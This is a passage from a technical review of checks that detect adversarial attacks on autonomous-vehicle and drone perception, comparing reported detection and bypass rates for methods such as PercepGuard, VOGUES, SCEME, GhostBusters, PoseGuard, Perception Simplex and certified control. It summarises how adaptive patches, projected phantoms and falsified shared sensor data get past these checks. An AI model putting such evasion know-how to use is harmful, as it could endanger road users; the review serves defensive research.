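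In another simulation, the attacker could alter more than half of the image rather than just a patch on the car. PercepGuard then flagged only 42 per cent of misclassifications on real video when it used boxes alone, compared with 97 per cent on simulated video when it also used both speeds.

In the road trials, one human-driven vehicle followed another, and Man and colleagues analysed the recordings afterwards. The attacker displayed ordinary pictures or optimised patterns on the vehicle ahead. With the vehicle's own speed as an input, PercepGuard flagged 43 of 45 attacks, which is compatible with a true rate of about 85 to 99 per cent. Both attacks it missed used pictures of people while the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal walking speed. None of the adaptive patterns bypassed the check on the road, but they corresponded to the smallest patch in the simulations, which had a bypass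 rate under 1 per cent. The trials did not include the larger patches that had worked better.

### Matching an object to its visible parts

A false track can also move as its class should. For example, an attacker could make the car ahead appear to change lanes, which is normal movement for a car. *VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) therefore checks the image for evidence that the object is where the tracker has put it. It targets track hijacking and attacks that suppress tracks, and also covers misclassified and deleted objects.

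VOGUES takes the camera images and the tracker's boxes. A separate set of neural networks finds visible parts, such as a person's head and limbs or a car's wheels and bumpers, and groups them into objects. The check draws a box around each group and compares it with the tracker's boxes using

overlap = area shared by the two boxes / total area covered by them.

Each tracked box must match exactly one group of parts of the same class, with an overlap of at least 0.5. An unmatched group of parts suggests that the system has lost a real object, while an unmatched box suggests that the box has moved away from its object. If every box is matched, a second network checks whether the parts move naturally over time. This check is meant to catch attacks that also shift the parts, which often produce a body with impossible limbs.

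The overlap rule tolerates small shifts. Two boxes of equal size still overlap by 0.5 when one has moved sideways by a third of its width. For a car 1.8 metres wide seen from behind, that is 0.6 metres. VOGUES could therefore accept a track that is off by that much if the parts are in their true place.

Muller and colleagues tested VOGUES on pedestrians in 19,562 still images and on vehicles in 197 driving videos. It flagged 99.5 per cent of the successful attacks on pedestrians and all of those on vehicles, whatever the type of attack. In physical trials, it flagged every attack on pedestrians. For vehicles, it flagged 30 of 33 track hijackings and 33 of 36 misclassifications. Most of the attacks it missed involved distant vehicles in the dark. It raised false alarms in 1.8 per cent of attack-free cases in driving and 3.0 per cent in video surveillance.

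Muller and colleagues measured how strong a disturbance an adaptive attack needed rather than its success rate, because with no limit on strength an adaptive attack could always be made to work. On average, adaptive attacks needed disturbances 49.9 per cent stronger than the non-adaptive versions did, or 21.9 per cent stronger without the network that checks the parts' movement. These results are less reassuring than the abstract's claim that adaptive attacks need disturbances 30 times as strong as earlier attacks did.

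A further test, on 40 simulated driving videos, restricted the attacker to surfaces that a projector could reach but still did not limit the projector's brightness. VOGUES flagged 10 per cent of the attacks and another 5 per cent failed to achieve their goal, so the bypass rate was 85 per cent. On the road, where daylight and street lighting weakened the projected patterns, VOGUES flagged every adaptive attack that fooled the tracker. Its protection against adaptive attacks therefore depends largely on how strong a disturbance the attacker can produce, and attacks that don't use a projector may not be limited in the same way.

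### A later test on drones

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) tested both checks against an attack that the checks' designers had not devised. The target was a drone that follows a person by camera and keeps its distance by holding the person's bounding box at a constant size. When the person opens an umbrella with a printed pattern, the tracker's box shrinks to a small part of the umbrella. The drone's software takes the smaller box as a sign that the person has moved away, so the drone flies closer.

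A plain version of the attack only shrinks the box. An adaptive version shrinks it gradually, gives it a person's proportions and, when VOGUES is in use, imitates a person's body parts. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm, averaged over four trackers.

| Check | Normal tracking | Ordinary umbrella | Plain attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PercepGuard | 0.7% | not reported | 60.7% | 2.8% |
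| VOGUES | 3.7% | 66.3% | 88.8% | 52.4% |

PercepGuard almost never flagged the adaptive attack because the boxes still looked and moved like a person's. Meeting this condition did little to weaken the attack. Its average success score fell from 78.7 to 76.8 per cent against one tracker and rose from 35.6 to 51.1 per cent against another.

VOGUES flagged just over half of the adaptive attacks, but it flagged an ordinary umbrella even more often, so an operator could not use its alarm to tell the two apart. This result is less certain than the one for PercepGuard. Xie and colleagues used PercepGuard's released network, but they had to train their own version of the VOGUES network that evaluates movement because its designers had not released theirs. They also had to adapt the check to a tracker that follows only one object.

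### Failures of a check, and attacks it was not built to detect

PercepGuard's designers built it to detect a false class. In the drone attack, the object really is a person and the false information is its distance, so the 2.8 per cent does not show that PercepGuard fails at its main task. It did fail at that task against the designers' own adaptive patches, which got a car past the check as a person in up to 12.6 per cent of attempts, and on the two missed pictures at walking speed.

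The drone result does count against a broader suggestion by Man and colleagues, that PercepGuard could potentially detect track hijacking too because an attacker would find it hard to keep a false track's motion consistent. Xie and colleagues managed something very similar. VOGUES's failure is harder to excuse because its overlap rule is supposed to catch moved and resized boxes, although an umbrella that hides the body makes the task unusually hard.

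A lidar-based attack on trajectory prediction exposes the same gap in driving. The attack shifts a vehicle's boxes slightly without changing its class, and a consistency check flagged it in only 4 of 400 scenes (1 per cent), which is lower than the rate at which PercepGuard flags normal tracks. A small shift can matter because prediction extends recent movement into the future. If a parked car's box drifts sideways by 0.3 metres in half a second, the tracker may estimate a sideways speed of 0.6 metres per second. A prediction three seconds ahead then moves the car another 1.8 metres, possibly into the self-driving vehicle's lane. A car could still move this way, so detecting the error would take an independent measurement of the car's position, with a tolerance smaller than the shift.

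Attackers can also target an object's identity. *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes several of PercepGuard's designers, describes attacks on the step that matches detections to existing tracks. These attacks can lead to wrong predictions of where objects will go. If the tracker confuses two pedestrians, both still have the right class and may move normally, so checking their motion against their class may not reveal the error.

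The drone figures apply only loosely to cars. The drone judged distance from the size of a box in a single camera image, whereas many self-driving systems measure it with lidar or radar, which would show that a person who seemed to recede was not moving away. The person being followed also had to point the umbrella at the camera. Xie and colleagues gave PercepGuard only the boxes, not the drone's own speed, although Man and colleagues had found vehicle speed to be the most valuable extra input. The tests of both checks used recorded video with the pattern added digitally, so they did not measure whether an alarm would have come early enough to stop the drone.

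The method of attack applies better to cars. An attacker who optimises a disturbance over a sequence of frames can make the boxes both move plausibly and change size, and a car's camera tracker has no obvious protection against that. A camera-only driving system that estimates distance from apparent size would be the most vulnerable.

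## Agreement with the scene, with other models and with other vehicles

A motion check tests an object using only its own sequence of boxes, so an attacker who controls the boxes can satisfy the check. Other checks compare a detection with the rest of the scene, the output of a second neural network, or the measurements of another vehicle nearby. All of these depend on the reference staying intact when an attacker corrupts the detection.

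### Objects that usually appear together

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2020) believed their paper, *Connecting the Dots*, was the first to defend an object detector by comparing each object with its scene. In their example, an attacker alters a stop sign so that the detector classifies it as a speed limit sign. The stop line, street nameplate and zebra crossing around it are still typical of a junction, where a speed limit sign would be out of place.

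Their check, SCEME, works with Faster R-CNN, a detector that first proposes regions of the image that may contain an object and then classifies each region. SCEME links every region to every other region and to the image as a whole, and learns four kinds of relationship from training images:

- regions that cover the same object should have the same class;
- some objects tend to occur together, in typical relative positions and sizes;
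- some objects tend to occur against certain backgrounds;
- objects tend to suit the scene as a whole.

For each region, SCEME produces a context profile, a list of numbers that describes the region's appearance and how the rest of the image influences its interpretation. It passes the profile to an auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. Each object class has its own auto-encoder, trained on unattacked images. If an attack makes the detector report a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the auto-encoder for speed limit signs receives a profile typical of a stop sign and reconstructs it badly. A large error triggers the alarm. An auto-encoder for background is meant to expose regions where an attacker has hidden an object.

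Li and colleagues tested SCEME on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two public collections of labelled everyday photographs, and reported a ROC-AUC above 0.95 in most cases. ROC-AUC is the probability that a check gives a randomly chosen attacked example a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A check with a ROC-AUC of 0.95 may still miss many attacks or raise frequent false alarms in use. If the scores of normal and attacked examples follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that flags 10 per cent of normal examples would catch about 85 per cent of attacks, but one that flags 1 per cent would catch only half. At ten frames a second, flagging 1 per cent of normal frames would still produce a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

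The attacker in these tests knew everything about the detector but did not try to evade SCEME. The attacker changed only one object or one patch of background, so SCEME could still use the surrounding scene as evidence.

### Changing the context as well

Yin, Li and colleagues (2021), who included several of SCEME's designers, removed that restriction in *ADC*. Their attacker tries both to fool the detector and to keep the auto-encoders' errors low. SCEME computes its context profiles from the same pixels as the detections, so an attacker who can alter the image can alter both.

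Yin and colleagues tested a white-box and a grey-box attacker. The grey-box attacker knew how SCEME worked but not its trained weights or training images, so it had to develop the attack on a substitute detector and a substitute check, trained on similar photographs. Both attackers tried to have an object detected as a chosen wrong class, hide it, or create a phantom object.

The paper's "bypass rate" is the share of attacks that evade the check, out of those that fooled the detector. It is higher than the bypass rate defined earlier, which also counts attempts that failed to fool the detector. The table gives the white-box results, and the overall bypass rate in it is the product of the two published figures.

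| Images and goal | Attempts that fool the detector | Of those, evade SCEME | Overall bypass rate | Overall bypass rate of a non-adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, wrong class | 89% | 91% | 80% | 19% |
| VOC, hidden object | 99% | 87% | 86% | 30% |
| VOC, phantom object | 68% | 96% | 66% | 39% |
| COCO, wrong class | 87% | 84% | 73% | 11% |
| COCO, hidden object | 91% | 76% | 69% | 11% |
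| COCO, phantom object | 66% | 86% | 57% | 15% |

Yin and colleagues report fooling rates above 85 per cent and evasion rates above 80 per cent in most cases. Phantom objects were harder to create, but those that the detector registered usually passed the check.

The threshold favoured the defender because it allowed false alarms on 10 per cent of normal images. Even so, on VOC the check flagged only 4 to 13 per cent of the successful adaptive attacks, so an alarm was hardly more likely on an attacked image than on a normal one. The check worked slightly better on COCO.

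Secrecy helped very little in the grey-box test on VOC, where 87 to 96 per cent of the attacks that fooled the detector also evaded SCEME, almost the same share as in the white-box test. The main difference was that hiding attacks fooled the detector in 85 per cent of attempts instead of 99 per cent. The grey-box attacker still knew the design and had suitable training data, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who is unaware of the check.

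It is much less certain how much of this carries over to a car. Yin and colleagues digitally altered stored photographs, usually across the whole image, and did not use a vehicle or camera. Shen and colleagues note that such results don't show whether an attacker could produce the same pixel changes in the real world, or whether the detector's error would change what the vehicle does.

Another experiment confined the changes to the target object's own region, which is closer to a physical attack. This lowered the overall bypass rate on VOC from 80 to 59 per cent for wrong classes and from 66 to 33 per cent for phantoms, but only from 86 to 79 per cent for hidden objects. Yin and colleagues explain that a missing object generally doesn't conflict with its surroundings. A road without a pedestrian is normal, so context is a poor safeguard against hidden objects, the error most likely to cause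 a collision.

The attack succeeded less often in images with more objects, probably because it had to keep more of them consistent. In one example, it made the detector report a car as a television and part of the car park as a table, so that the television would fit the scene. VOC images contain only 2.3 objects on average and COCO images 7.7, so busy streets may offer more protection than these photographs did.

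Context checks can also fail without an attacker, because dangerous scenes are often unusual. Few training images show a mattress on a motorway or, as in Tempe, a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. A check that deletes whatever looks out of place would remove some of the objects that matter most for planning. It is safer to use context to question an object's class than to question its existence.

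### Projected pedestrians and signs in advertisements

Some attacks use a picture of an object instead of altering a real one. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, showed such pictures to two commercial driver-assistance systems, Tesla's Autopilot on a Model X and the Mobileye 630. Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of a road when a stop sign appeared for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a digital billboard. It also braked for a picture of a pedestrian that the researchers projected onto the road. The Mobileye device issued notifications about signs that did not exist.

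An attack can also use a printed picture. *bAdvertisement* (2022) describes an attack that hides a road sign in a poster, and attributes its effect to commercial systems that ignored a sign's colour and surroundings. All these results concern systems that are now at least four years old, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla's software followed a "better safe than sorry" policy, braking for objects the camera reported even though the radar and ultrasonic sensors had found nothing. Such a policy would keep an object if any one sensor reported it, which lets phantoms through.

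Their own check, GhostBusters, uses only the camera. Four small neural networks examine a detected object, each looking at one property:

- light, since a projection or a screen may be brighter than a real object in the same place;
- context, since road signs don't normally stand inside advertisements;
- surface, since a projected pedestrian may have the texture of the asphalt beneath;
- depth, since a picture is flat.

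Another model then combines the results. *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms*, a 2023 patent application for a check of this type, specifies that the combining model receives the networks' internal representations rather than four separate decisions. The combining model can therefore learn that a slightly odd surface matters more when the depth is also odd. An earlier version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, from January 2020, used only the three cues other than depth and reached an AUC of 0.99.

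With all four cues, GhostBusters detected 99.4 per cent of the projected or displayed objects and raised no false alarms in the test. If the test had included 1,000 independent real objects, for instance, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per object. At that rate, a car with ten objects in view, at ten frames a second, would raise a false alarm about every three seconds.

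The four cues make it hard to pass off a flat picture as a real object, but they don't help detect a solid imitation. A fake sign on a real pole at a plausible junction has normal light, surroundings, surface and depth. Like CARLO, the check can't restore missed objects.

*PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines physical and behavioural cues to catch misclassified objects. According to its code release, the system uses statistical models together with fixed physical rules, and it also proposes the object's likely true class. This is more useful than an alarm alone, because a planner can do more with "probably a stop sign" than with "probably not a speed limit sign". However, it also gives attackers a new way to cause harm if they can make the check replace a correct class with a wrong one.

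Yu and colleagues tested their system on datasets and in real driving. On repeated drives with and without the check, the vehicle's path differed on average by less than 3 centimetres in each direction. The check evidently didn't disturb the steering much, although an average over a drive could hide a needless stop. They also report that the system withstands adaptive attacks. As with the motion checks, such a result is more convincing when an independent team has also tried to bypass the check. PercepGuard did much worse when an independent team tested it.

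### Two tasks on the same image

Many driving systems already run several networks on each camera image. An object detector draws a box around each object, while an instance segmentation network marks its exact outline. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, August 2026) proposed comparing the two. VOGUES does something similar with an object's visible parts, but this check uses whole objects and a single frame.

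A box from the detector and an object from the segmentation network match if they have the same class and overlap sufficiently, for example by 0.5. The consistency score for the image is equivalent to

*C* = 2*M* / (*D* + *S*),

where *M* is the number of matched pairs, *D* the number of objects from the detector and *S* the number from the segmentation network. If both find the same ten objects, *C* is 1. If each reports ten objects but only two match, *C* is 0.2. The check raises an alarm when the score falls below a threshold.

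Chen and colleagues tested all 30 pairings of six detectors and five segmentation networks on 1,000 driving images from BDD100K. A white-box attacker altered the whole image to disrupt one network in each pair. The AUC was above 0.85 for every pair, above 0.95 for most, and 0.999 for the best.

Surprisingly, pairs of networks with similar designs were best at raising an alarm. An attack on one network also disrupted the other, but the two made different mistakes, so their outputs hardly matched. In one such pair, an attack on the detector cut its accuracy from 30.2 to 0.2 on a standard scale from 0 to 100, and the segmentation network's from 19.8 to 1.5. This would have raised a clear alarm, but neither network would have produced an object list usable for driving. Under the same attack, the accuracy of a segmentation network with a different design fell less, from 21.0 to 9.4, so the pair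 that is best for raising an alarm is not the best for replacing lost objects.

Chen and colleagues then attacked both networks in one pair at once. They designed a joint attack only to make both networks fail, and an adaptive attack to make their wrong outputs agree as well.

| Images | Average consistency score | Detector accuracy | Segmentation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.91 | 29.8 | 19.8 |
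| Attack on the detector alone | 0.10 | 0.04 | 7.1 |
| Attack on the segmentation network alone | 0.06 | 18.2 | 0.01 |
| Joint attack on both | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Adaptive attack on both | 0.52 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The adaptive attack raised the score but did not bring it close to normal, and the check still achieved an AUC of 0.95 against the version of the attack that put most weight on agreement. SCEME did worse against ADC, but the two tests are hard to compare. ADC targeted one object and the actual quantity that SCEME measures. The attack by Chen and colleagues tried to cause as many errors as possible everywhere, and it measured agreement between the networks' preliminary proposals instead of the final score. They acknowledge that the attack's design could be improved.

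An attacker on the road would more likely want to affect a single object, which the score is poorly suited to detecting. If the detector loses one pedestrian out of ten objects and the segmentation network still finds all ten, *M* is 9 and *C* is 18/19, or 0.95. Unaltered images averaged only 0.91 in the table, so a threshold low enough to accept normal images would miss this attack whenever the other nine objects matched. If the attacker hides the pedestrian from both networks, *C* returns to 1. A check that listed each unmatched object near the vehicle's path would raise more false alarms but could catch a pedestrian hidden from only one of the networks. It would still miss a pedestrian hidden from both.

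Chen and colleagues also ran one physical trial, in which they drove a car towards a printed stop sign designed to fool the detector, starting from 50 metres away. The detector failed at 25 and 20 metres, but the segmentation network still recognised the sign, and the check detected the difference in real time on the car's own processor. The check only logged the alarm, so the trial did not show how the car would have responded to it. The sign was also not designed to fool the segmentation network.

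### Another vehicle's view

Two networks that process the same image are both exposed to any fault in it. A second vehicle views the scene from another position, so it can see behind a parked van that blocks the first vehicle's view. Nassi and colleagues point out that a car without a link to other vehicles has no third party to validate what it perceives, but they expect such links to reduce the opportunities for projection attacks, not eliminate them.

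In collaborative perception, vehicles exchange sensor data by radio and combine it into one view of the scene. They can send raw point clouds, bounding boxes for detected objects or, most commonly in research, learned features. This exchange gives attackers a new way to interfere, because a participant can send false data. Authentication confirms which vehicle sent a message but not whether its contents are true.

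*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, May 2026) studies an attacker who controls one participating vehicle. The attacker has white-box access to the shared perception model, which is plausible if all the vehicles run the same software, but does not know how the victim tracks objects or plans its path. The attacker shifts the apparent position of a real car by up to half a metre per frame, rather than adding or removing a car. As in the earlier attack on trajectory prediction, the repeated shift makes the victim predict a lane change that isn't happening. The reverse attack makes an obstacle in the lane appear to move out of it.

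This violates the assumption that false data will differ greatly from honest data. CAD, an existing defence, builds a map of free and occupied space for each vehicle and looks for places where the shared result contradicts it. A false car 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide on an empty road creates a conflict of about 7 square metres, but shifting a real car sideways by half a metre creates one of only 2. The paper gives CAD's threshold as 2.7 square metres in one place and 1.7 in another, so such a shift is at best a borderline case for detection.

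All detection rates in the study come from thresholds that flag 5 per cent of unattacked cases, so an alarm that went off at random at that rate would detect 5 per cent of attacks. In single-frame tests with shifts of 0.5 to 2 metres, CAD detected 14 to 73 per cent of attacks, depending on the model and the version of the attack. When the attacker used smaller shifts over several frames, CAD's detection rate fell to between 5 and 13 per cent. CAD misses these attacks because the shifts are small, and spreading them over time makes small shifts sufficient for the attacker. Two defences that compare whole feature maps did no better, with rates of 4 to 9 per cent, because the attack changes only a tiny part of the map and barely affects the average.

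### PoseGuard

Zhang and colleagues designed PoseGuard to concentrate on the objects that matter. It works in three stages:

1. It selects objects whose predicted paths come close to the vehicle's own planned path.
2. It compares the shared detection of each selected object with what the vehicle's own sensors detect, and examines only those that disagree.
3. It cuts out the features around the object from each vehicle's data, compares them in pairs and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

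PoseGuard detected 58 to 84 per cent of the shifts spread over several frames on OPV2V, a simulated dataset, and 49 to 53 per cent on V2X-Real, which comes from real vehicles. This is much better than CAD, but detecting about half of the shifts in real data is far from reliable, even though the attack was not designed to evade PoseGuard.

In the same study, the full attack exaggerates its false features so that they outweigh the honest vehicles' data, and PoseGuard mostly detects this exaggeration. A version without the exaggeration moved the boxes less reliably but looked almost normal, so an attacker trying to evade detection would probably use it. The table uses the single-frame results and counts a shift as successful if the final box overlaps the attacker's intended position by more than 0.5. The bypass rates are estimates that assume PoseGuard flags successful and failed attempts equally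 often.

| Perception model and data | Full attack: succeeds / flagged | Full attack: bypass rate | Plainer attack: succeeds / flagged | Plainer attack: bypass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttFusion, simulated | 75% / 96% | 3% | 42% / 9% | 38% |
| V2VNet, simulated | 94% / 99% | 1% | 68% / 15% | 58% |
| CoBEVT, simulated | 93% / 98% | 2% | 62% / 10% | 56% |
| AttFusion, real | 76% / 81% | 15% | 58% / 9% | 53% |

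When PoseGuard is present, the plainer version of the attack is more dangerous than the full version, even though it fools the detector less well. A tester who ranked attacks by how well they fool the detector would therefore choose the wrong version. The estimates are somewhat too high, because an older attack that hardly moved the boxes on average also "succeeded" in 9 to 19 per cent of cases, presumably where the intended shift was very small. Zhang and colleagues used only the full version in the tests over several frames, so nobody has shown that the plainer one can produce a false lane change.

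PoseGuard's second stage may be another weak point. If a car 1.8 metres wide is detected half a metre to the side of its true position, the detection still overlaps the true position by 0.57. If the stage accepts any overlap above 0.5 and a half-metre difference in position, it will treat the two detections as agreeing and never examine the features. The single-frame tests skipped the first two stages, so they could not reveal such misses.

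Finally, Zhang and colleagues tested the attack in closed-loop runs in the CARLA simulator, where the victim vehicle could react. When the attacker made a car in the next lane seem to move into the victim's lane, the victim braked needlessly in 9 of 12 runs, and it slowed by 11.7 km/h on average. When the attacker made a stationary obstacle seem to be outside the lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs, and some runs ended in a collision. The attack failed in the other runs for different reasons. In one, the car that seemed to change lanes was too far ahead for the planner to react. In another, the attacker altered only every other frame, so the obstacle reappeared in the lane in the unaltered frames. PoseGuard flagged the attack in all 22 runs, but with so few runs its true detection rate could be as low as 85 per cent. Zhang and colleagues left the question of how the vehicle should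 respond to an alarm for future work.

The simplest response would be for the vehicle to ignore shared data about any object it can see well itself. That would stop this attack on nearby cars without having to detect it. The vehicle would then rely on others only for what it cannot see, such as the child behind the van, where it has no measurements of its own to check their data against. Even an honest vehicle may be wrong about such objects. If both cars run the same detector, both may well miss an object with a deceptive shape.

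## Independent second channels and monitors of detector failure

Two copies of the same detector in one vehicle can miss the same object. A second channel reduces this risk by detecting obstacles with a simpler method, separate from the main detector, and it can apply the brakes itself. A cheaper approach keeps one detector and adds a monitor that uses the detector's internal signals to predict whether the detector has just missed something.

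According to *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, the Boeing 777 backs up its complex flight controller with a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747. This is an example of the Simplex architecture, which pairs a capable controller that is hard to verify with a simple, carefully verified one that takes over when necessary. But in a standard Simplex design both controllers rely on the same perception system, so if that system misses a pedestrian, neither controller will brake.

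### A simple obstacle detector that can brake

Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, extended the idea to perception. In their design, Apollo 5.0 drives the car, while a separate safety layer runs Depth Clustering, an older lidar method that uses geometry instead of a neural network. They focused on missed objects after reviewing official reports on four fatal crashes. In each crash, the system had failed to detect an obstacle or had ignored it.

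The safety layer has an easier task than the main detector. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know how far away an obstacle is and which stretch of road it blocks. It doesn't need to know what the obstacle is, or how tall it is unless the car could pass underneath. Underestimating the distance only makes the car brake early, but overestimating it can cause a crash. Bansal and colleagues therefore limited only overestimates, to 10 centimetres plus 5 per cent of the true distance.

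Depth Clustering works through each vertical column of lidar points from the bottom up. It assumes that the lowest point is on the ground, then calculates the slope of the line from each point to the next:

*α* = arctan(difference in height / horizontal distance).

On a flat road, the slope stays near zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees from one point to the next, the algorithm labels the upper point and every point above it in the column as part of an obstacle.

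Suppose the lidar is 2 metres above the road, its beams are 1 degree apart, and a box stands 20 metres away. The beam 6 degrees below horizontal reaches the road at 19 metres, just in front of the box. The next beam, at 5 degrees, hits the box 25 centimetres above the ground. The slope between these two points is about 14 degrees, so the algorithm detects the box. If the box were 20 centimetres high, the second beam would pass over it and the algorithm would miss it.

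The same geometry gives the lowest obstacle that the algorithm is certain to separate from the ground at each distance. Bansal and colleagues derived these limits for upright and sloping surfaces, raised obstacles and sloping roads, and bounded the effect of measurement noise. For the roof lidar on Waymo's data-collection cars, the limit was below half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres. Nobody can yet derive such a limit for a neural detector. The limits hold only under certain conditions:

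- Every beam that hits a solid surface must return a measurable signal. This excludes extremely reflective, absorbent or transparent surfaces.
- The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, which means about 17 centimetres at 75 metres.
- The lidar must have measured some ground in front of the obstacle. With Waymo's roof lidar, this excludes anything closer than 6.7 metres.

Haze and fog also shorten a lidar's range. Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb is that haze cuts it to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a 75-metre range would shrink to 7.5 metres in haze.

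### From a missed object to the brakes

Whenever either detector produces new output, the safety layer checks each obstacle it has detected. It takes no action on obstacles that the main object list already covers. For each of the others, it calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop, allowing for the obstacle's speed and maximum possible acceleration. If they could, it applies the brakes.

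Braking prevents the collision only if the safety layer detects the obstacle early enough. For a braking rate *a*, a processing delay *L* and an available stopping distance *D*, the highest safe speed is

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*.

In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 metres per second (64 km/h) when a stationary car is ahead. This implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres. The simulated lidar had a range of 100 metres, but its beams were too far apart to guarantee that it would detect the car any earlier.

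The limit is also somewhat optimistic. It is based on a delay of 10 milliseconds, but the slowest measured times were 38 milliseconds for detection and 10 for the remaining steps. A lidar that completes ten sweeps a second can add another 100 milliseconds before it first measures the obstacle. With a total delay of 148 milliseconds, and braking at 6 metres per second squared instead of 7.5, the limit falls to about 15 metres per second, or 54 km/h.

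Bansal and colleagues tested the safety layer's detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public dataset, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and counted none as misses, attributing 153 to inaccurate labels and ten to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. This is a good result, but the designers judged the disputed cases themselves, and successive frames often show the same vehicle. If the 16 scenes are a random sample, finding no misses is still compatible with the detector missing an obstacle in up to 17 per cent of scenes.

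Bansal and colleagues simulated 2,400 runs in which the car approached a stationary vehicle at 5 to 40 metres per second, from 10 to 100 metres away. In one third of the runs, they made Apollo's object list omit the vehicle. In another third, the car braked as hard as it could from the start, which is the best possible response. Below 17.71 metres per second, both sets had the same outcomes, so the only crashes were ones that immediate braking could not have prevented. Above that speed, the safety layer sometimes detected the vehicle too late.

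The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away, but not a pedestrian who steps into the road. It also does not cover needless braking, because the analysis leaves out the later steps that group points into objects and filter out noise. In one simulated drive past a vehicle in the next lane, the safety layer caused some extra braking but hardly changed the car's speed. One drive is far too little data to estimate false alarms per hour.

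### Errors and attacks that the second channel can miss

Perception Simplex checks only whether the main object list contains an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a deer that jumps in front of the car. The safety layer brakes if Apollo has missed the deer, but releases the brakes once Apollo reports it, even if the car then hits the deer. They argue that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and that the safety layer cannot make that judgement.

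As a result, the safety layer doesn't respond when the detector finds an obstacle but gets its class or velocity wrong. The Tempe crash is one of the four that motivated the design of Perception Simplex. As described, the system would probably not have braked for Elaine Herzberg, because Uber's software had detected her and was wrong only about her class and predicted path.

Bansal and colleagues inserted faults directly into the object list and excluded lidar spoofing, so their results cover perception failures of any cause but not attacks on the sensor. An attack that deceives only the neural detector should be the easiest to catch. The altered traffic cone that Apollo's camera and lidar detectors both missed still reflected laser pulses, so the geometric method might well have found it. Nobody has tested this or tried to design an object that both the neural detectors and the geometric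 method miss.

Attacks that remove an obstacle from the lidar data, such as mirrors and jamming, are harder to catch because Apollo and the safety layer share that data, so the geometric method may have nothing to cluster.

The safety layer may make phantom objects easier to create. It does not require an obstacle to look like a car, and if it detects an object that Apollo hasn't reported, it treats the object as one Apollo missed. False points that Apollo correctly ignores could then trigger the brakes. This is the usual drawback of keeping every object that either channel reports.

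### Making the main system supply the evidence

Chow and colleagues considered a second channel with simplified perception but rejected it. They wanted a monitor that was simple enough to verify, intervened only when necessary, and prevented collisions under a wide range of conditions. They argue that a conventional monitor cannot meet all three requirements because distinguishing real danger from harmless sensor data requires complex perception.

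Chow and colleagues' main example is falling snow, which reflects laser pulses. A simple monitor could brake whenever 10 per cent of the lidar points are too close, but then snow would stop the car on an empty road. With a threshold of 90 per cent, it would miss a motorcycle. They also discuss Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. In their view, it can intervene reliably and only when needed, but nobody can verify it fully because it depends on the car's entire perception system.

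In certified control, the main system must show that its next action is safe. It sends the monitor a certificate containing the proposed action, selected sensor measurements that support it, and, where necessary, an interpretation of those measurements. The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the main system can choose measurements but cannot invent or alter them.

To continue straight ahead, for instance, the main system selects lidar points beyond the car's stopping distance. Each one is evidence that a laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. The monitor checks that the points span the width and height of the lane and leave no large gaps. This check is simple, even though the main system may need a complicated algorithm to find suitable points among snowflakes. In the prototype, the monitor had 82 lines of code and the system that prepared the certificates had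 2,231. A later paper, *Certified Control* (2021), adds a formal verification of the lidar certificate.

The size of the permitted gaps determines which obstacles the monitor can rule out. With one setting, the certificate ruled out anything at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance from 70 mph. Chow and colleagues note that this would rule out a car at 96 metres but not a motorcycle. At 16 metres, the stopping distance from 50 km/h, the same setting would rule out anything wider than about 15 centimetres, including almost any pedestrian. Smaller gaps require more points and more checking time.

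Chow and colleagues tried the lidar certificate on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car, using confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The monitor accepted certificates from which the main system had correctly removed the confetti. When the researchers made the main system remove the cables too, the monitor found the gaps and blocked the car. These trials show that the mechanism works, but they were too few and too small to measure error rates.

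Chow and colleagues claim that nobody can forge a certificate, so an attacker could not use one to pass off a dangerous action as harmless. This is plausible for an attacker who has compromised the main system's software, but it does not hold for one who spoofs the lidar, because the lidar would sign the false measurements too. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that their design still depends on trusting the sensors.

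Even so, the design should cope better with missing lidar data than Perception Simplex does. If an attacker removes an obstacle's points and leaves a gap, the certificate fails and the car doesn't proceed, whereas Perception Simplex would find no obstacle and let the car continue. To get past the certificate, an attacker has to replace the missing points with false, more distant ones, perhaps with a mirror. These are inferences from the two designs, because neither team tested such attacks.

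The need for positive evidence can also cause unnecessary stops. A beam that hits nothing returns no point, so an open road with only sky behind it may not supply enough points for a certificate. The monitor cannot tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, because both leave the same gap. Richmond (2020), in *“Certified Control” Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, also lists a lack of awareness of time as a limitation. One lidar sweep can show that the lane is clear now, but not that a pedestrian is about to enter it.

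### Comparing models inside a safety zone

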